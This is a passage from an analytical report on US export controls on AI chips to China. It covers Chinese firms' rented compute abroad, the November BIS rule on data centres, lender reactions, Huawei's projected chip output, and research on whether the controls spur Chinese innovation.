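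Southeast Asian operators borrowed heavily to meet the demand. Loans to data centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region grew from almost nothing in 2023 to more than $49 billion, according to Bloomberg data cited in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). Tan expects much of the region's new capacity to serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it for five to seven years. In August, Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reported that Chinese cloud companies and data centre operators were also expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

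Some of the best-documented deals are smaller or further away:

- **Tencent** agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 per chip.
- **ByteDance** gained access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway. Its Singaporean subsidiary, Spring, rented them from the British company Nscale and supplied 73 per cent of Nscale's 2025 revenue, according to Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*.
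- **INF Tech**, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train AI for finance and science, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025.

### Between 670,000 and 9 million

Cloud providers do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, so *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculates an upper and a lower bound.

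The upper bound starts from Epoch AI's count of all the AI chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon had sold from 2022 to the end of 2025:

| Step | H100-equivalents remaining |
|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20 million |
| Subtract sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips | 16 million |
| Subtract chips that cloud providers have set aside for leading American AI developers | 11 million |
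| Sort out Nvidia's smaller customers | 9 million |

The last figure covers all the chips that anyone in the world could rent. Chinese companies would reach it only if nobody else rented any. It would also be extremely expensive. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, the annual bill would be:

9,000,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $158 billion

That is nearly as much as Alibaba's entire revenue at its current rate.

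The lower bound of 670,000 is the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies have disclosed, so it leaves out every deal that stayed private. The upper bound is much higher because it measures what Chinese companies could have rented. King thinks the lower figure is closer to the truth if the press reports are accurate.

ChinaTalk's central estimate of about a million is also much nearer the lower bound.

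### Customer checks and the Remote Access Security Act

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers check the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. They would have had to collect details such as names, addresses and means of payment, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the proposal.

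The 2024 proposal for customer checks would have done more to improve the estimates than to restrict China. ChinaTalk argues for such checks because the US government needs to know how China uses rented chips, even if it does not block the rentals. But the proposal covered only American providers and their resellers, so a Singaporean company that bought its own Nvidia chips and rented them to Alibaba would not have had to report anything.

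The Remote Access Security Act would go further by defining remote access as an export. BIS could then require licences for renting chips in both foreign and American data centres, and could penalise providers that broke the rules. The House passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, and has since passed a revised one. The bill is still not law. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, listed it on 4 December among the legislation still to come. It is not one of the three chip bills that Bloomberg found in the negotiated defence bill.

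Even if the Act passed, it would not affect any rental until BIS wrote regulations under it. Mike Lawler, the Republican congressman who sponsors the bill, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls. Tan points out that threatening to use the new power could itself be useful in negotiations with Beijing.

### How the November rule works

BIS used its existing power over chips to act without waiting for Congress. It now requires a licence to send chips to a data centre that will rent out a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule does not treat remote access itself as an export, although some reports say it does. Wiley concludes that BIS has greatly narrowed its 2009 position without abandoning it.

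Suppose a Japanese cloud company orders 1,000 H100s for a data centre in Osaka and plans to rent them all to a company in Shanghai. The rule would apply as follows:

1. The exporter finds out how much computing power the data centre will provide to companies from China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million TPP, the BIS measure of chip speed, and 1,000 H100s have about 15.8 million.
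2. It looks at where each customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. The Shanghai company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.
3. It adds up linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the Japanese company ran 500 chips in Osaka and 500 in Tokyo as one system, they would count as 1,000.
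4. If the exporter knows that the total will exceed the limit, it needs a licence before it ships. BIS presumes that the exporter knows if a foreign data centre cannot or will not disclose its owners, Faisal reports.
5. BIS reviews the application case by case, without a presumption of denial.

If the Japanese company instead rented the chips to Japanese customers at first and switched to the Shanghai company a year later, it would need a licence for the change, even if it had no part in the original export. BIS can require this because its regulations treat a change in the use of controlled goods within a foreign country as a transfer.

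The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, which social media companies and online shops use to choose which videos or products to show, because it judged that they pose less of a threat to national security. ByteDance can therefore keep renting large numbers of chips to recommend videos, but the same chips can also train a language model. The provider has to know what its customer is running, and Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor this.

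Data centres that were already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Those that miss the deadline could keep running their existing chips but might struggle to buy more. Chips already in transit on 19 November can arrive without a new licence until 21 December if the shipment meets certain conditions.

### What fits under the limit

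An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

For the B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, the highest TPP comes from its 4-bit speed:

13,500 trillion operations per second × 4 bits = 54,000

12,000,000 ÷ 54,000 ≈ 222 B300s

Nvidia's B300 servers typically hold eight chips, so 27 servers would be within the limit and 28 would exceed it. The known rentals are far larger. Counting each Blackwell chip as a B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, gives these totals:

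| Customer and location | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Norway | 2,000 | 72 million | 6 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |

A company could still do useful training below the limit. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.788 million hours of work on H800s, which are as fast as H100s apart from their links. On 757 H100s, it would take:

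2,788,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,683 hours, or 153 days

Training a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take about 170 days if every chip ran at its full rated speed. Chips never do so in practice, so training would probably take more than a year. Under the limit, companies can therefore run experiments and adapt finished models, but training a new leading model at a single site without a licence is impractical.

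### The first weeks

Nvidia began limiting these rentals before BIS acted. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that in early November Nvidia told its cloud partners that most of their business had to come from outside China. After BIS announced the rule, Nvidia warned customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients (Morales, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, 2026).

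Some sellers have gone further than either Nvidia or BIS. They now refuse to supply cloud companies that will rent any computing power to Chinese customers, according to a CNBC report relayed in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending the servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told buyers in the region that even their existing orders will not arrive.

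Thousands of B300s have gone up for sale, many originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers. Stan reports that Asian data centres are looking for American tenants and that the price of renting a B300 fell by about 7 per cent in a month. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* also describes a sudden surplus. The chips that Chinese companies lose can therefore go to their competitors at a lower price. But according to Downing, black-market prices had risen to $2.8 million for a rack of B300s before the rule. If chips stay cheap outside China and expensive inside it, smuggling will become more profitable.

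Lenders also reacted quickly. Bloomberg found delays, extra reviews or missing lenders for four loans worth $7.8 billion in total. Faisal names three of the borrowers, and the Chinese financial site CFi.CN adds a loan in Thailand:

| Borrower | Loan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, Malaysia (customers include ByteDance) | $6.6 billion | Some lenders are waiting for further checks |
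| Aolani, Singapore (ByteDance) | $480 million | Several banks are reassessing it |
| Digital Halo, Malaysia (Alibaba) | $372 million | One bank decided not to take part |
| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | A private credit fund withdrew |

Bloomberg did not report that any of the four had been cancelled. Citigroup and JPMorgan added a clause to the Bridge loan that makes the borrower responsible for complying with US export rules, and a breach could let the lenders declare a default. Bridge once supplied Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that US authorities have investigated over missing chips, according to Dina's *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (2026). Other lenders want proof of a US export licence before they release money for chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026).

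SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This figure cannot be added to the loans because the same project may appear in both.

Delayed loans mainly affect capacity that would have opened in 2027 or later, not chips that are already running. Bankers in Singapore expect loans for AI chips in Southeast Asia to slow for 6 to 12 months. Even if Washington withdrew the rule, analysts at S&P Global Ratings think lenders would stay cautious because lenders have seen how far American policy can reach.

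### The effect on training

Nobody can yet observe an effect on Chinese models, because the rule is weeks old, existing rentals can continue until February, and most of the training for a model released this winter will have happened before the rule took effect. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max the same week BIS announced the rule.

The possible loss can be estimated in the same way as the gain from smuggling, using Epoch AI's finding that the world's AI computing power doubles about every seven months. ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. If Chinese companies lost everything they rent abroad, the delay would be:

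months lost = 7 × log₂((1.8 million + chips rented abroad) ÷ 1.8 million)

| Estimate of chips rented abroad | H100-equivalents | Months lost |
|---|---|---|
| King's lower bound | 670,000 | 3 |
| ChinaTalk's central estimate | 1,026,000 | 5 |
| ChinaTalk's upper estimate | 1,800,000 | 7 |

Chinese companies will probably keep access to some of these chips through licences, small rentals and the exemption for recommender systems, which would reduce the immediate loss. The loss could still grow, because they had expected to rent much more in new data centres and to use Nvidia's later chips there.

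Losing access to rented chips will also affect some companies more than others. ByteDance and Alibaba relied heavily on rented chips for their best models, so they have more to lose than a company that trains mostly in China. This difference could help researchers measure the effect. If ByteDance and Alibaba kept pace with DeepSeek before 2027 but fell behind during that year, the loss of rented chips would be a likely reason. The comparison would be imperfect, because ByteDance and Alibaba can also afford to buy more chips in China.

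Chinese companies could move their largest training runs to data centres in the United States, which the rule does not cover. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. Tan predicted in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage this. But American agencies could watch the companies more closely there, and Congress might close this route as well.

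### Serving users outside China

According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train at home and run their models abroad. The limit makes this fairly practical, because a finished model needs far fewer chips than a training run. If Moonshot stored each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters in 4 bits, or half a byte, the model would take up:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

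A server with eight B300s has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, so it could hold one copy of K3 with room to spare. Moonshot could run 27 copies in one data centre without reaching the limit, and each copy can answer many people at once. It could rent the same number of servers from an unconnected provider in another country. This would cost more to manage than one large site, but it would put the chips closer to users.

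A very popular service could still outgrow these small sites, and this would hurt Chinese cloud companies' plans more than their current business. They earn 90 to 95 per cent of their revenue in China, according to an analyst interviewed by Goldman Sachs, but count on foreign markets for growth. Alibaba has warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centres abroad (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Its AI cloud and computing revenue still rose by 53 per cent in the July to September quarter, to about $9 billion, and much of the demand came from China.

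Chinese developers that publish their models' weights are less exposed. A foreign company that runs a downloaded copy of K3 for its own customers is not supplying computing power to a Chinese company, so its chips should not count towards the limit.

### More demand for Chinese chips, but not more supply

A company that can no longer rent Nvidia chips has an obvious reason to buy from Huawei, or from Alibaba, which designs its own. But Chinese factories cannot quickly replace what the rentals provided. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of an H100's 8-bit speed, so replacing ChinaTalk's central estimate would take:

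1,026,000 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1.35 million processors

That is more than Huawei could have made from all two million dies it obtained from TSMC by deception. CFR calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. In the next year or two, the extra demand is therefore more likely to raise prices and lengthen waits than to get enough chips made to replace the lost computing power.

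### Objections and replies

Supporters of the rule argue that it makes little sense to forbid selling a chip to a customer but let the same customer use it over the internet. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed it as closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). Many critics accept this logic but question whether the rule can work, or whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

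**Customers can split their orders.** A Chinese company could rent 7,000 H100s by taking 700 from each of ten unconnected providers, without any provider exceeding the limit. This would work well for answering users' queries or running separate experiments, but badly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside a data centre. Better methods for training across many sites would reduce this problem. If the customer connected the sites itself, BIS might count them as linked, but each provider would see only its own part.

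**Shell companies can conceal who is renting.** The public may learn little even about a genuine subsidiary. Nscale's filings for its American stock market listing did not directly mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. The presumption of knowledge helps, because a data centre that refuses to identify its owners becomes a risk for every seller, but it works less well against a customer with convincing false papers. Companies that really do move their headquarters and parent company out of China may also fall outside the rule, even if their researchers stay in Shanghai.

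Cloud providers will have to do much of the enforcement, since BIS already struggles to check physical shipments. Large providers can afford lawyers and investigators, but a small one may find it cheaper to refuse all Chinese customers. That would make the rule stricter in practice than BIS intended and hurt Chinese companies whose rentals are still legal.

**The legal claims about the past are open to dispute.** Morrison Foerster warns that the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers remotely. A provider accused of an old violation could cite BIS opinions from 2009 and 2014 that treated remote computing as outside its regulations. BIS could answer that those opinions covered the service, not the export of the chips used to provide it. That answer would be weaker if BIS knew about the rentals for years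 and did nothing. The future requirement is easier to defend, because BIS has long set conditions on who may use exported goods.

The uncertainty may be greater because the officials who have to interpret the rule did not draft it. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

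**Washington may lose information and leverage.** American intelligence agencies can obtain data about foreigners from US cloud providers, so a Chinese laboratory that rents from one may reveal what it is building. The agencies would learn less if the laboratory moved to Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. However, they have much less access to Malaysian or Japanese providers, and most of the known rentals were with such providers. Tan adds that Washington can cut off rented computing only once, and might have wanted to save that threat for a crisis. But Chinese companies could have used the wait to train better models.

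Some critics also doubt that the individual rentals were large enough to matter. Tan writes that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells were enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. This understates what the Blackwells could do, because DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which together had only about 40 per cent as much computing power.

**Data centres may turn to Chinese suppliers.** An operator in Malaysia that wants Chinese tenants could avoid American paperwork by installing Huawei chips. Tan cites a forecast that Southeast Asia's data centre market will grow 42 per cent faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years, so losing it would matter to Nvidia. For now, Huawei has few chips to spare for export, and operators with empty servers are looking for American customers instead. Huawei would become a practical alternative only once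 Chinese factories could supply both China and its neighbours.

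## Do the bans speed up China's own chip industry?

Opponents of the chip bans argue that the bans push China to build the industry Washington fears. These critics claim both that the bans make Beijing and Chinese companies more determined to replace American chips and that the bans leave them better able to do so. The first claim can be true without the second, because a company that loses its supplier may try much harder to make a product and still lack the machines to make it.

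China was determined to build its own chip industry before the bans began. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014. Its 2017 AI plan identified hardware as a weak point, and heavy state spending followed, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Huawei unveiled its first Ascend AI chips in October 2018, seven months before BIS put the company on the Entity List.

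Those plans won few customers, however. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 per cent of them on Western hardware. In January 2024, iFlytek, which had been on the Entity List since 2019, released what was reportedly the first model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Beijing was already paying to build a domestic chip industry, and the bans gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from it.

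### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Its newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's share of Nvidia's output is:

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the share is only 6 per cent. But ChinaTalk counted 904,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese companies' own chips at the end of 2025, and Huawei alone could nearly double that in a year.

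Much of this production depends on foreign memory, as Epoch AI's breakdown shows:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, cheaper memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

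About a third of the Huawei chips use foreign HBM. These chips supply roughly 40 per cent of the computing power, because the older 910C, which uses foreign HBM, is faster than the 950. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in late 2024, before the American control took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Many of the 910C's processor dies also came from TSMC, through Sophgo's orders. Huawei's growth since 2024 is therefore only partly evidence that Chinese factories have improved.

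### Memory now, chip performance later

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity. It devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, using figures from SemiAnalysis, expects 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

Huawei has designed its chips around this shortage. When a model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte read from memory. Writing the answer depends much more on memory speed. The 950PR is designed for processing the prompt and uses cheap memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes per second. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which delivers 4 terabytes per second and is better at writing the answer.

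To find out what China could sustain after the stockpile is gone, Epoch AI also estimated how much computing power Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. Nvidia's lead is then the product of two ratios:

lead = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of computing power per gigabyte of HBM

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The memory ratio falls because CXMT makes more HBM and wastes less of it. The other ratio rises because Nvidia is increasing the computing power of each chip faster than Huawei can. By 2028 Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents a year this way, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's expected output.

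Huawei's chips are weak largely because of the limits on SMIC, which makes them. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to draw its finest patterns in several exposures, which slows production and makes errors more likely. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC on a similar process. China is developing its own advanced lithography machines, but Epoch AI doubts that they will be ready before 2030.

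Huawei hopes to get around the problem by stacking one layer of processor on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports that this raised the transistor density of its 2026 phone chip by 54 per cent. Its first AI chip to use the technique is due only in 2030, partly because AI chips are so much larger. Suppose 70 per cent of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work. With the same rate of defects, the share of working 800-square-millimetre dies would be:

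0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 12%

A two-die stack works only if both dies work. If Huawei paired untested dies at random, about half of the phone stacks would work, but only 1 or 2 per cent of the large stacks would. Any faults in joining the dies would lower these figures. Testing the dies first would prevent many of the failures, but Huawei would still have to throw away most of the large dies.

The export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of them, earned about 27 per cent of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. So the controls on lithography have helped push Huawei towards a method whose tools it can still buy. They may have improved Chinese engineers' skill at stacking chips while holding back their ability to make each layer.

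### How the forecast could be wrong

The estimate for CXMT depends heavily on timing. Epoch AI treats the yearly wafer figures as levels reached only in December and assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together these assumptions cut the number of chips made with Chinese HBM in 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If they are wrong and SMIC could supply enough processors, Huawei could make 960,000 of the 950DT with Chinese memory instead of 240,000:

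880,000 + 720,000 × 0.5 = 1.24 million H100-equivalents

That would still be only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's output. Smuggling is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI inferred the amount from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls the result highly speculative. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

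The choice of measure makes more difference. By total memory speed, which matters greatly for serving users, Nvidia's lead in 2028 would be about 32 times instead of 100. Huawei also connects far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, up to 8,192 in a design due at the end of 2026. However, messages between distant chips may have to pass through congested links.

The forecast is also least certain for the years when China's investment should produce results. In a rough, optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI has Huawei producing 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but several times all the computing power China had at the end of 2025. Huawei could supply much of the Chinese market without coming close to Nvidia's output. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, would add to the total, though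 they compete with Huawei for the same memory.

The bans may help Huawei most with software. Its programming software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. CANN should improve as more developers have to use it, and Chinese developers may be more willing than closed American laboratories to share the details of their models with Huawei. Nvidia improved CUDA in a similar way. But Epoch AI notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, which limits how much Huawei can learn from their use of CANN.

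### What happened when Washington allowed sales

The licences for Nvidia's H200 provide a rough test of whether selling chips to China makes Beijing less determined to replace them. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of more than 3.4 million that sellers requested, according to congressional records described in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Four companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, including Tencent and Alibaba, accounted for 31 per cent of the approvals. Washington cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the H200.

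Beijing then held back most of the chips. China's planning agency reviews every purchase separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, although their American licences reportedly allowed up to 100,000 each. In early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so Beijing was keeping out as much computing power as Huawei produces in about eight months:

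600,000 ÷ 880,000 × 12 ≈ 8

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive at the time, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

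Supporters of withholding chips can fairly conclude that Beijing keeps supporting Chinese suppliers even when American chips are on offer. Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, but should prefer Chinese processors for inference. Under that policy, American sales would help China with training, where Huawei is weakest, and leave Huawei a protected market for inference. But the bans may still have strengthened Beijing's determination. By 2026 China's leaders had seen Washington cut off one company after another, and they might otherwise have welcomed the H200.

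Supporters of chip sales to China can point to strong demand from Chinese companies. The price of a server with eight H200s roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the export rules allow, for over $35 billion. This demand supports Huang's claim that Chinese developers would stay with Nvidia if they could, but it doesn't show that sales would slow Huawei down, because Beijing never let the chips in on a large scale. For a fairer test, Washington would have to guarantee sales for several years, so that Chinese officials had less reason to fear another cut-off.

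### Did earlier controls increase Chinese research?

The best evidence that controls can stimulate research comes from a 2007 BIS rule that restricted exports to China of certain dual-use goods for military purposes. BIS had drafted a list of 77 product types but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 2001 to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

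Their method subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. Suppose firms in both groups filed 10 patents a year before the rule, and afterwards the restricted group filed 16 and the other group 12. The estimated effect would be:

(16 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 4 patents, or 40 per cent of the earlier level

The study's actual estimates were:

| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Value of controlled goods imported from the United States | −89.5% |
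| Value of controlled goods imported from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | +41.3% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |
| Patents on controlled technologies by the firms' Chinese suppliers | +361% |

The suppliers' patents in other fields did not increase significantly, so they seem to have concentrated on what their customers could no longer import. This is good evidence that controls make suppliers try harder, but much weaker evidence that they succeed. A patent application does not show that a product works as well as the import it was meant to replace, so SMIC could file many more patents and still be unable to match TSMC. The 2007 rule also covered a wide range of goods, some of them probably much easier to copy than an EUV machine.

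Other studies disagree about whether the restrictions increase Chinese innovation. CEPA's *US China tech controls face problematic diagnosis* cites research finding that dual-use controls between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese technology firms to produce more high-quality innovations. But *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) suggests that losing the American market weakened some Chinese companies' incentive to innovate, so they filed fewer patents abroad. It also found that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields compared with other fields. Chinese engineers may therefore have had fewer new American inventions to learn from, though companies also file fewer patents where they expect to sell less.

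### Losses to American suppliers

The bans could also narrow China's gap by weakening the American companies it is trying to catch. The main evidence is the New York Fed study *Securing Technological Leadership?*, in which Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) found that suppliers lost $130 billion in market value. They used a commercial database to identify the American suppliers of 732 Chinese organisations on three BIS lists, including the Entity List, then compared these suppliers with unaffected companies of similar size in the same industry.

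When BIS listed a customer, the supplier's share price fell by 2.5 per cent more than would otherwise have been expected. The average loss was $857 million across an estimated 150 suppliers. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not replace the lost customers, but their capital spending did not fall significantly. The researchers take this to mean that the controls forced short-term cuts without greatly changing the companies' long-term investment opportunities. The fall in share prices reflects the damage investors expected, which they may have overestimated.

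A reply in *Back & Forth 5*, a debate published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, accepts that controls reduce American profits but argues that relative position matters more. On this view, losing a sale to Huawei does less harm than having a foreign competitor make the sale and help China reach the frontier. Crosignani and colleagues found signs that both Chinese and other foreign suppliers replaced American ones. Listed Chinese companies formed new links with Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers from outside the United States earned more after the listings. ASML, for example, sold more lithography machines to restricted Chinese companies until the Dutch government limited its exports several years later.
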